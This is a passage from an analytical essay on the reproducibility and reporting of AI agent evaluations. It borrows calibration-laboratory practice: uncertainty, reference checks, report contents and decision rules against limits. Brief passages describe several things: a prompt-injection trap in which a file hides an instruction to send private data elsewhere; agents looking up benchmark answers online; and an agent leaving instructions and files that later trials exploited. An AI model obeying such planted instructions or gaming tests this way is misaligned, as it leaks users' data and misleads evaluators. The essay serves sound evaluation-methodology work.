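The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in token limits and in how their programs extracted the answer from the model's text. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points even though the model and the questions were the same.

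The network calls the updated results aligned, but the British and American scores may still disagree. It doesn't explain its "±", though the values after it match one standard uncertainty, calculated with the textbook formula for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Doubling those values gives an E of 1.02, slightly over the limit. Because both institutes used the same questions, this calculation overstates the uncertainty of the difference, so the true E is probably higher. The American and Singaporean teams used the same worked examples in their prompts, which might explain why their scores are closer.

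On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the same model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. A large E here would not be evidence about any institute's competence, because the different prompts gave each institute a different measurand.

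A second exercise, in February 2025, covered tests in several languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that reviewers interpreted answers differently despite detailed guides and thorough discussion of the grading criteria.

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands, one on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, the other on hacking. In the first, Singapore ran the main tests and several institutes graded the transcripts, so the strand compared graders more than complete evaluations. France and South Korea also ran variations, France with a different model and South Korea with other temperatures and model sizes. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A typical trap was an ordinary request to read a file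 that contained a hidden instruction to send private data elsewhere.

People and AI graders then judged whether the agent had behaved safely. The organisers left the AI graders' assessments off the annotation sheets to keep the human verdicts independent. According to UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI graders disagreed with the human verdicts in 23% and 28% of cases on average, and the AI graders were usually more lenient. In some trials the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because the harm was incomplete.

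The human verdicts were also an imperfect reference. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same transcript, and that some forced a pass or fail where others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. One agent's English pass rate is 57% in the Canadian team's appendix and 60% in the French team's. This small difference might come from how the teams treated unassessable cases, but any claim about an AI grader's accuracy should still include the uncertainty of the human verdicts.

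The hacking strand was closer to how calibration laboratories compare results. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 simpler hacking tasks. For the baseline, they agreed to use the same temperature and tools, ten attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied different settings, such as the prompt or the token budget.

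The institutes analysed the results by model, benchmark and setting, and used the baseline runs mainly to confirm that their set-ups were consistent. The strand was therefore more a shared experiment than a proficiency test, but it still produced useful advice on planning comparisons. Depending on the model, 49% to 57% of the InterCode tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so comparing single attempts would have been very noisy. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

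Institutes have continued to work together since then. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a bilateral test with South Korea, and the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) soon after the model's release. Institutes in such projects could turn part of the work into a proficiency test with little extra effort if each submitted a score and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results.

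### Rerunning published scores

Outsiders can also compare their own results with a published score. An early example involves LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023. Two published scores for it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, were 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference of nearly 15 points came from the harnesses, which for a question benchmark are the programs that put the questions to the model and score its answers.

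*Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public database for evaluation results, with entries for more than 22,000 models. It keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records and includes the provenance information that explains the difference. Readers can't tell from the records which score is better, because there is no reference value for LLaMA's knowledge. Batzner and colleagues also record whether the model's developer or an independent party ran each test, so readers can compare a developer's own score with an independent one.

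If an outsider uses a different harness, a gap between those two figures is hard to interpret. The developer could have made a mistake or chosen flattering settings, or the model could work better in one harness. A rerun is more informative in two stages. The outsider first uses the developer's exact configuration and calculates E to check the published score. They then switch to their own harness to see how much the score depends on the configuration. The first stage is impossible if the developer hasn't released the harness.

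A rerun can reveal faults in the original evaluation or in the rerun itself. Anthropic, for example, began its experiment on memory limits after finding that its own scores did not match the official leaderboard's.

### Errors that everyone shares

Sceptics can object that comparisons encourage false confidence. If ten laboratories calibrate their blocks against a reference that is 40 nm longer than its certificate states, their results will agree and all be wrong by 40 nm. Metrologists had a well-known problem of this kind with the kilogram, which a metal cylinder near Paris defined until 2019. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms. Nobody could tell whether the cylinder had become lighter or the copies heavier, and by definition the cylinder always weighed exactly one kilogram.

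Agent evaluators share far more than a metal cylinder, because they often download the same tasks, container images and grader. In the 2025 exercise, the instructions for InterCode's task 79 called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts. In task 7, the agent had to download a file that anyone could open in a normal browser, but the virtual machine couldn't find the site, and both models failed all ten attempts. Any other institute with the same files and network settings would have had the same failures, so a good E would not have revealed them.

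Running a known solution as a script inside the virtual machine would have caught the fault in task 7. It would probably have missed the one in task 79, because whoever wrote the solution would have used the correct file name without reading the instructions, so someone also has to check the transcripts. A keyword search of the InterCode transcripts found signs of environment faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, although the agents could still have solved many of those tasks another way.

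Rerunning an evaluation with the same grader also repeats the grader's errors. Zhu and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench Verified showing that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect because the tests had missed faulty patches. Repeating those tests in another laboratory would have confirmed the wrong positions. Reports can share an error too. The detailed analysis of the 2025 exercise found that higher temperatures reduced Model E's success and had little effect on Model F's. The report's list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake.

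The objection is right that agreement is weak evidence when evaluators share most of their equipment. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that something differs. The institutes had written separate code and used two evaluation platforms, and they found the problem with Singapore's first GSM8K score because their results disagreed. After the second exercise, Singapore AISI concluded that consistent infrastructure makes joint testing more efficient and effective. It does, but it also removes the differences that would expose a fault in the infrastructure.

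Calibration laboratories deal with this by measuring some items in a different way, for instance by checking a gauge block with a laser as well as a comparator. In a joint agent test, most institutes could use the common package while one built its own environment and grader from the written task descriptions. This would be slow and expensive for 89 tasks, but probably affordable for ten or fifteen of them chosen at random. Someone building a task from an instruction that names the wrong file would easily notice the error.

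## What evaluation reports disclose now

An evaluator who wants to rerun or rebuild someone else's test has to start from what that person published. Calibration laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, which lists what a report must contain. Agent evaluators instead have voluntary guidance, some of it still in draft, and a choice of templates. Their reports are often informative, but what they leave out varies from one report to the next.

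### Official guidance

In the United States, the main document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it sets out preliminary practices for testing language models and agents in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI announcements still did not include a final version.

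NIST has since renamed the centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The centre's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on how to run a different kind of test, the uplift study, which measures how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

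The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is finished, but it doesn't cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results. It therefore contains no agreed international rules for reporting an agent's score.

Much of the guide would still be useful to them. The network tells evaluators to record the model version, provider, code commit and all settings, and to keep complete logs of both the model's work and the grader's. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging, tuning or final run, and note which settings they tried and discarded. The network considers it best practice to draft the report before testing begins, and to have the draft and the planned experiments reviewed and approved.

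However, the guide has evaluators record more than they report. Its explicit reporting instructions cover the purpose of the evaluation, the reasoning effort, the uncertainty and any remarks by the model about being tested. Most of the other items only have to be documented, which an evaluator could do in a private log. A private log is enough for finding a mistake later, but it doesn't help a reader compare two published scores.

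The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes broader demands. The network notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means the result is sound for the test itself. If the memory limit kills the agent's test runs, a conclusion that the model codes poorly lacks internal validity. *External validity* means the result carries over to real-world conditions, so a test without network access may have little of it for programmers who work online. The word *reproducibility* alone doesn't specify which conditions may change between the two runs, whereas the metrologists' definition does. A developer could also demonstrate all three to a regulator without publishing the evidence.

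The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers agents more specifically than the other documents do. In its section on reporting, they ask for confidence intervals, a discussion of known flaws and their effect on scores, and results for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. But they wrote it for people who build benchmarks. Someone who runs an existing benchmark on a new model has different things to disclose, including the machine they ran it on.

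### Templates for documenting evaluations

Several research groups have proposed standard forms for this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) compares fifteen earlier efforts with its own. In that comparison, Eval Factsheets and EvalCards partly cover what a report should contain, but neither provides a format for data from individual runs. A completed form could therefore describe a benchmark well and still omit what happened at a particular step of a trial.

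*Every Eval Ever*, the shared database with the two conflicting LLaMA scores, has the opposite emphasis. Each record describes the source, model, configuration and results, and can optionally include data on each task. For agents, Batzner and colleagues added fields for the tools and the sandbox, and the optional task data can include every tool call and the sandbox's logs. Few fields are compulsory, and the record marks an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. This policy lets the database include old results that a stricter format would reject, but many records have little detail as a result.

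Evaluation Cards combine these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and information about the models. Software fills in most fields, because forms that people have to complete by hand have rarely caught on. The system flags missing settings, sparse documentation, conflicting scores, and scores that only one party has reported. It gives no grades, and Reuel and colleagues say its purpose is to make omissions visible.

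Reuel and colleagues chose the six columns in their comparison table, so it is unsurprising that only Evaluation Cards get full marks in all of them. The distinction between describing a benchmark and recording a run is still useful. An agent evaluation needs both, and the memory limit belongs in the record of the run.

### The June 2026 audit

Reuel and colleagues used their system to audit public reporting as it stood on 4 June 2026. The data covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, so one group might hold results for GPT-5's accuracy on one part of a maths test.

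To pass the reproducibility check, a question-and-answer result had to include only the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. An agent result also had to include the evaluation plan, which describes the steps of the run, and the run's limits, such as caps on time or tokens.

| What the audit found | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of these settings missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
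| Evaluation plan and limits missing | 100% | Combinations from agent benchmarks |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% | 28 fields, across 635 benchmarks |
| Results from only one party | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores further apart than the 5% threshold | 94 groups, or 51.9% | 181 groups with several reporting organisations |

Where both developers and independent evaluators had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6% of them on average. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and least common for safety benchmarks (0.8%), so agent scores are less likely to have been checked by someone outside the developer.

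These figures describe the contents of a database, which came from the logs of three evaluation programs, leaderboards copied by software, and volunteers. If a developer publishes the temperature in a footnote and a leaderboard copies only the score, the audit counts the temperature as missing. The 100% figure for agents is the clearest sign of this, because at least some evaluators do publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues could compare typical published token budgets on several benchmarks. The audit is much better evidence that conditions get separated from scores as results spread than that evaluators fail to publish them. Either way, someone who looks only at the leaderboard doesn't see the conditions.

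The database is also incomplete, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Batzner and colleagues had counted more than 200,000 results and 22,235 models in *Every Eval Ever* a month earlier, so the audit either covered only part of that database or counted the entries differently.

The documentation figure needs even more caution. A score of 10.7% corresponds to 3 of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the program that generates these descriptions. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore seems to show mainly that the program hadn't yet described most of the benchmarks, and it doesn't establish that their creators documented them badly.

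The finding on conflicting scores has a different weakness, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. Suppose it means 5 percentage points, and two evaluators run the 89 tasks from the uncertainty budget under identical conditions. Their scores would differ by more than 5 points about 29% of the time with one trial per task, but only about 2% of the time with five. The threshold can also miss real conflicts on large benchmarks. The British and American scores for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K differed by only 1.6 points, but this was slightly more than their uncertainties allowed.

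The share of results with a gap above the threshold also depends on the denominator. Of the about 900 model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, 7.2% showed such a gap. The 51.9% figure comes from the much smaller set of groups whose scores were on the same metric.

Some of the conflicts are far too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Other conflicts may come from ambiguous names. One organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another gave it 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can misclassify benchmarks with ambiguous names, which would also create false conflicts.

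The audit is too lenient in one respect. Its reproducibility check doesn't require a record to mention hardware or random seeds, and the agent settings it does require don't include memory or network access. Someone with all the required settings for the calendar repair would still not know why the operating system had killed the tests.

### An independent report, condition by condition

In July 2026 CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a 21-page report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It covers question benchmarks, agent evaluations, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. The table checks the report's capability tests against nine conditions that matter for an agent's score. The last column has examples from other 2026 documents.

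| Condition | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Lower-precision version, on CAISI's own servers | Claude Fable 5.1, with two named substitute models (Vals AI) |
| Harness | Inspect's standard agent; an adapted version for one benchmark | Claude Code 2.1.207 (*GLM-5.3*) |
| Tools | No list | Generic harness based on computer-use tools (OpenAI) |
| Network | Not stated | Only essential sites, such as package servers (*GLM-5.3*) |
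| Resources of the agent's machine | Not stated | – |
| Budget | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages | Up to 128,000 output tokens and a 1-million-token context (*GLM-5.3*) |
| Trials | Not stated | Weighted average of three runs (*GLM-5.3*) |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors | A ± beside the score (Vals AI) |
| Exclusions | One score estimated from part of the tasks | Score recalculated with assisted tasks as failures (Vals AI) |

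The report is strongest on how CAISI ran the model. Staff downloaded GLM-5.2 and served it themselves, choosing the lower-precision version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. They then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two question benchmarks to rule out configuration errors. This is a sensible check against a reference, but it tests only the model and its server, so it would not have revealed a fault in the agents' virtual machines.

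CAISI also discloses settings that changed the results. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths benchmarks and says that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 ± 0.8 on one of these benchmarks, so the prompt's effect was far larger than the stated uncertainty. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget.

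CAISI weights the tokens it counts toward an agent's budget. Each output token counts as 1, each unique input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeated ones, adds 0.02. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique ones, but the harness resends the conversation so often that total input reaches 10 million, the weighted count is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 492,000. That trial would fit within CAISI's budget of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, while an evaluator who counts every token equally would record 10.2 million. The weighting probably reflects cost better, but readers can't compare the two kinds of budget without the formula, which CAISI, to its credit, publishes.

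A reader has to infer the number of trials from the reported uncertainty. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified as 75.3 ± 2.0. The ± 2.0 matches the standard error for one attempt at each of 489 tasks, and the same is true for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 73.6 ± 2.8 would fit about 250 tasks. CAISI may have tested it on only half of the benchmark, but doesn't mention this in the report.

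Two more details are unclear. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but the report describes it as having 489 and doesn't explain the difference. The report also says the score is the percentage of relevant test cases that the repaired code passed. SWE-bench normally counts a task as solved only if all the tests pass, and the standard errors suggest that CAISI did the same. If so, the report describes its measurand loosely.

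The missing network policy is the most surprising gap, because CAISI had already found agents looking up benchmark answers online and had taken its coding evaluations offline. The coding evaluations in this report were probably offline too, but only a reader who knows CAISI's earlier work could guess that. The report also gives no network policy for the cyber benchmarks, for which CAISI had previously allowed access to some sites.

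### What developers publish

Developers' documents can be just as specific. Z.ai's model card for its next model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the exact version of Claude Code used for PostTrainBench, along with the effort level, temperature, output limit, context length and number of runs averaged. For another test, it reports that the agent could reach only sites essential for installing tools, to prevent cheating. These are several of the conditions missing from CAISI's report. Restricting access this way is a good precaution, although CAISI's logs had shown that an agent can find a fix on a permitted package server.

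System cards cover much more than agent scores, which affects how easily a reader can find the conditions under which agents were tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, and includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is also divided by risk, with separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. This arrangement is more convenient for readers who want to know about a particular danger than for those who want to compare the token budgets of all the tests.

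Developers also choose test conditions according to the claim they want to make. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company used a generic harness to compare fairly how often different models caused unintended harm on a computer. To find out how well the model could exploit software vulnerabilities, OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards. Both choices are reasonable, and stating them tells readers that the second result describes what the model can do rather than the product they can buy.

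A model's name may not show which model did the work, because safeguards can now switch models partway through a trial. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, which can hand the work to the weaker Opus 4.8 when they detect a sensitive request. R&D World (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from Anthropic's system card of 88.0 for Mythos and 84.3 for Fable. The same row lists 83.4 for GPT-5.5 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own harness. The Fable and GPT-5.5 scores are less than one point apart, but the two products differ in their models, safeguards and possibly harnesses.

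According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that summarises the card, 20.9% of Fable's trials on this benchmark fell back to Opus 4.8. The blog also says that Anthropic usually averaged five trials at maximum effort and took competitors' scores from their own publications without rerunning the tests. Anyone comparing scores would therefore have to check each competitor's document for the test conditions.

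Independent testing by Vals AI shows how much the counting rule can matter. Its report, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), names two substitute models that took over when Fable 5.1 refused. In one sentence, the report gives both the model's 85.02% score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the 79.03% it would get if every assisted task counted as a failure. Substitutes assisted on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the two percentages imply that 16 of those succeeded. The higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use the same substitutes, while the lower one counts only the tasks Fable completed alone.

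Reports also need corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a changelog dated two days after publication. One entry corrects the effort level at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Without the correction, an evaluator trying to repeat the best result would have used "max" and probably paid more for a lower score. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no changelog. It is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either somebody revised it after the cover date or one of the dates is wrong.

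### Why evaluators say less

*Contamination*, the risk that developers train on public tasks, is probably the best reason to withhold parts of an evaluation. The international network suggests keeping questions or answers private. CAISI did this with PortBench, its test of translating programs into other programming languages. GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on that test, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding.

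This argument applies to the tasks, the answers and most transcripts, since a transcript usually contains the task. It doesn't apply to the memory limit, the number of trials or the token budget, because a developer can't train a model on the fact that a machine had 4 GB of memory. For PortBench, CAISI published the harness and budget but kept the tasks secret.

*Security* can justify withholding more. A full account of a hacking test might include a working attack, and a list of dangerous biology questions could help the wrong people. CAISI says it used 30 malicious cyber requests and describes the kinds of activity they covered, but it describes the biology questions in only two sentences and doesn't say how many there were. Publishing that number would reveal very little to an attacker and would help readers judge how much of a difference between two models could be chance. Details of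 the harness are a harder case, because a harness that makes a model much better at breaking into computers is itself a dangerous tool.

*Trade secrets* limit what both testing companies and model developers disclose. A testing company with private benchmarks loses its main asset if the tasks leak, and model developers rarely explain how their servers work. CAISI could state the numerical precision of GLM-5.2 because it ran the model itself, but for the closed American models it could name only the type of service it had used. Trade secrets can even prevent a test from taking place. Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts for this reason.

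Cost justifies some omissions better than others. Repeating an expensive evaluation five times costs about five times as much, and measuring the effect of memory requires extra runs. The network accepts that outside evaluators often lack money and staff, and says it is still an open question which practices they should prioritize. But a program such as Inspect already logs many of the settings, so reporting them takes almost no extra work. An evaluator who runs only one trial per task to save money can still report that number.

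The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical details and wanted clear conclusions, so Evaluation Cards have two views of the same record. The research view lists each missing setting, while the summary view instead says in a plain sentence that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model. This seems better than leaving the details out, because a reader who doubts the summary can check them.

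Competition may be another reason, though evaluators are less likely to admit it. A developer whose model leads by two points has little to gain from reporting that the score varies by three. Competition could explain the audit's finding that developers documented even less than outsiders did, but the copying of scores from launch tables to leaderboards could explain it equally well.

Governments also withhold information about testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI. It had agreed in September to produce them, after the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Without those documents, outsiders have little basis for comparing the government's testing with the practices NIST recommends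 to others.

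## Writing a report that states its conditions

Readers can notice that a report omits the memory limit or the network policy only if they know to expect it. Clause 7.8 of ISO/IEC 17025 lists what laboratories include in their reports, and most of that list suits agent evaluations with small changes.

### The contents of clause 7.8

NIST (2019) illustrates the clause with an invented certificate for a kit of 21 weights. Within two pages, it gives the 1 kg weight a value of 1,000.000 82 g, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.92 mg, and records that the weights arrived with fingerprints and dents, and that staff cleaned them with cheesecloth and alcohol and left them beside the balances for seven days.

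| Required content | Where | In NIST's example | In an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item, with its condition if necessary | All reports | Weights, serial number 27269, dented | Model version or complete product, provider, safeguards |
| Method, with any deviations | All reports | Double substitution, a standard weighing procedure | Tasks, harness, budget and grader, with any departure from the benchmark's instructions |
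| Dates of the work and of issue | All reports | 12 and 13 January 2019 | First and last trial, date of issue |
| Statement that the results relate only to the items tested | All reports | Included | Statement that the score belongs to this configuration |
| Conditions that affect the result | Certificates always, test reports where necessary | 20.1 to 20.2 °C, air pressure, humidity | Memory, network, software versions, limits |
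| Uncertainty | Certificates always, test reports where necessary | 0.92 mg for the 1 kg weight, coverage factor 2 | The ± and its coverage factor |
| Traceability statement | Certificates only | To the international system of units, through NIST | None available; checks against known solutions and a reference model |
| Opinions, marked as such | Where appropriate | None | Views on why the agent failed or what it is fit for |

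The clause is less strict about test reports than about calibration certificates. According to *7.8.3 Specific Requirements for Test Reports*, an unofficial restatement, a test report needs an uncertainty in three cases: when it matters for the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, and when it affects whether the item meets a limit. *7.6 Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty*, from the same website, adds that a testing laboratory may estimate the uncertainty from theory and experience if the method rules out a rigorous evaluation.

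An agent evaluation is a test, so these weaker rules apply. But people mostly use agent scores to compare models or check them against a limit, and both uses require the uncertainty and conditions. It therefore makes sense for agent reports to follow the rules for calibration certificates on these two points. Agent reports need not meet the traceability rule, but the evaluator should state that the score has no traceability, so that nobody mistakes a signed log for a calibration.

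The clause also separates results from opinions. "Model M completed 60% of the tasks" is a result, and "Model M is ready to maintain small programs" is an opinion. Only authorised staff may give an opinion, and its basis must be stated. The laboratory must label any information that came from the customer. If a model's developer commissions the evaluation, the report should label everything the evaluator cannot check, such as the model's numerical precision, as information from the developer.

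After issuing a certificate, the laboratory can change it only through a further document marked as an amendment. A complete replacement needs its own number and a reference to the original, according to NIST. An evaluator who edits a score on a web page without noting the change breaks this rule. A leaderboard row could be acceptable if it linked to the full report, because the standard allows simplified reports when the customer agrees and the remaining information is readily available.

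The clause omits some things that matter for agents, because calibration weights don't take actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls for every agent evaluation to report the agent's credentials, any effect on other people or live services, and how often somebody intervened. It also calls for separate figures for tasks the agent technically completed and tasks it completed within the rules.

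### A sample report

According to OpenAI, the most useful reports state the claim the test is meant to check and share the evidence that the result is valid. The claim may be about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards work, or how it compares with other models. The report below is for a comparison. The laboratory, benchmark and results are invented, and the ± 3.6 comes from the uncertainty budget for 89 tasks.

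| Test report 2026-014 | INVENTED EXAMPLE |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and customer | Example Evaluation Laboratory, for Example Software Ltd |
| Purpose | To compare Model M with other models under the same conditions |
| Item | Model M, snapshot of 1 October 2026, high reasoning effort, through the developer's online service |
| Method | Repair Tasks 1.2 in Harness A 2.3, five trials per task, hidden tests as the grader |
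| Measurand | The item's average success rate over many trials at these 89 tasks, in Harness A 2.3, with at most 60 steps, one to three times the recommended memory, and ordinary load on the online service |
| Dates | Trials on 14 October 2026, 13:00 to 18:00 UTC; report issued on 21 October 2026 |
| Result | **60.0% ± 3.6 percentage points** (267 successes in 445 trials) |
| Uncertainty | Expanded, coverage factor 2, about 95% coverage. Standard uncertainties: trial variation 1.50, memory limits 0.58 (from another organisation's experiment), online service 0.58 (judgement), grader 0.50 |
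| Reference checks | Known solutions passed all 89 tasks and an idle agent passed none. The laboratory's reference model scored 48.3%, inside its usual limits of 43.5% to 52.5%. The result has no metrological traceability |
| Deviations | The benchmark permits open internet access. The laboratory permitted only a package mirror |
| Exclusions | Three of the benchmark's 92 tasks, because their known solutions failed. Three trials in which the machine did not start, which the laboratory repeated. All other trials count, including those that reached a limit |
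| Opinion | Model M seems to have most trouble with repairs that involve several files (J. Example, from reading 40 transcripts) |
| Not covered | This result does not cover other harnesses, open internet access, later versions of Model M, or repair tasks outside this set |
| Statement of conformity | None requested |
| Amendments | None |
| Authorised by | A. Example, head of testing |

A second page lists the conditions and the evidence for each:

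| Condition | Setting | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot of 1 October 2026 | Enforced | Same name in every request and reply |
| Precision and safeguards | The developer's standard service | Assumed | Statement by the developer |
| Harness | A 2.3 | Enforced | Commit in the log, no unsaved changes |
| Tools | Command line and file editor | Observed | Definitions saved from the first request of each trial |
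| Memory | Kill limit at twice the recommended amount | Enforced and observed | Container settings; peak use in each trial; four trials killed |
| Network | Package mirror of 1 September 2026 only | Enforced and observed | Test requests failed at the start and end of every trial; no other attempts in the log |
| Separation of trials | New machine each time, read-only mirror | Enforced and observed | File fingerprints matched before every trial |
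| Load on the online service | Ordinary | Assumed | No data from the provider |

The row on separation is based on *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026), which argues that an evaluator can treat trials as separate only with evidence that no relevant route connects them. The paper cites a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left behind instructions and files, which later trials found and used. Using a new machine for each trial doesn't prevent this if the agents can write to a service that all the trials share, so the mirror also has to be read-only.

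The exclusions can change the score considerably. Suppose the grader had been unable to decide 15 of the 178 trials that count as failures here. *AgentEval* (2026), a proposal for assessing agents, recommends two figures for such cases:

success rate among decided trials = successes / (successes + failures)

coverage = (successes + failures) / all trials

The first would be 267/430, or 62.1%, and the second 430/445, or 96.6%. An evaluator who published only the 62.1% would have raised the score by 2 points without mentioning the undecided trials.

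The "not covered" sentence follows an idea in *paper.json* (2026), a proposed format for papers that AI agents can read and act on. Authors would list what they do not claim, choosing the misreadings that seem most likely. This list is separate from the limitations section, which explains why results might not generalise. It is not yet known whether the list prevents misreadings, and *paper.json* describes its effect on AI readers as an untested hypothesis, but one sentence takes little effort to write.

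### Judging a score against a limit

Suppose the customer had also asked whether Model M stays below a ceiling of 62%. Such a ceiling might appear in a safety framework, a developer's published rules on what precautions a model needs at each level of capability. To answer, the evaluator needs a *decision rule*, which ISO/IEC 17025 defines as a rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating whether something meets a requirement.

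The easiest rule is *simple acceptance*, which compares the score with the ceiling. Model M passes, because 60.0 is below 62. JCGM (2012), in its guide to conformity assessment, gives a formula for the probability that an item is really within an upper limit, assuming a normal distribution:

probability = Φ((limit − result) / u)

Here u is the standard uncertainty, 1.78 points for Model M, and Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The term in brackets is 2/1.78 = 1.12, which gives a probability of 87%. So there is about a 13% chance that Model M's success rate under the stated conditions is above the ceiling, even though it passed. For a score just under 62%, the chance would be nearly 50%.

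UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's national accreditation body, argues that simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule without at least a cap on the uncertainty. In legal metrology, for instance, inspectors have combined simple acceptance with a cap on expanded uncertainty of one third of the permitted error. The 1 kg weight in NIST's example is well within that cap, with an uncertainty of 0.92 mg and a permitted error of 20 mg. Its measured error is only 0.82 mg, so practically any rule would pass it. Model M is much closer to its limit, so the choice of rule determines whether it passes.

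A *guard band* is a safety margin between the limit in the requirement and the limit that the laboratory applies to its results. With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, the acceptance limit is 62 − 3.6 = 58.4%, so Model M's 60.0% does not pass. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) lists several common guard bands with the risk of false acceptance for each. Applied to the ceiling of 62%, they look like this:

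| Guard band | Acceptance limit | Highest risk of passing a model that is over the ceiling | Model M at 60.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 50% | Passes |
| 0.83 × 3.6 points | 59.0% | 5% | Does not pass |
| 3.6 points | 58.4% | 2.5% | Does not pass |
| 1.5 × 3.6 points | 56.6% | 0.16% | Does not pass |

ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts. Under this rule, a score below 58.4% would be a pass, 58.4–62% a conditional pass, 62–65.6% a conditional fail and anything higher a fail. Model M would get a conditional pass, which is more informative than a simple pass or fail. The safety framework would still have to specify what the developer does next.

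Guard bands can also work in the other direction. JCGM gives the example of police who measure speed with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for measured speeds of 107 km/h or more. This protects innocent drivers but lets some guilty ones go.

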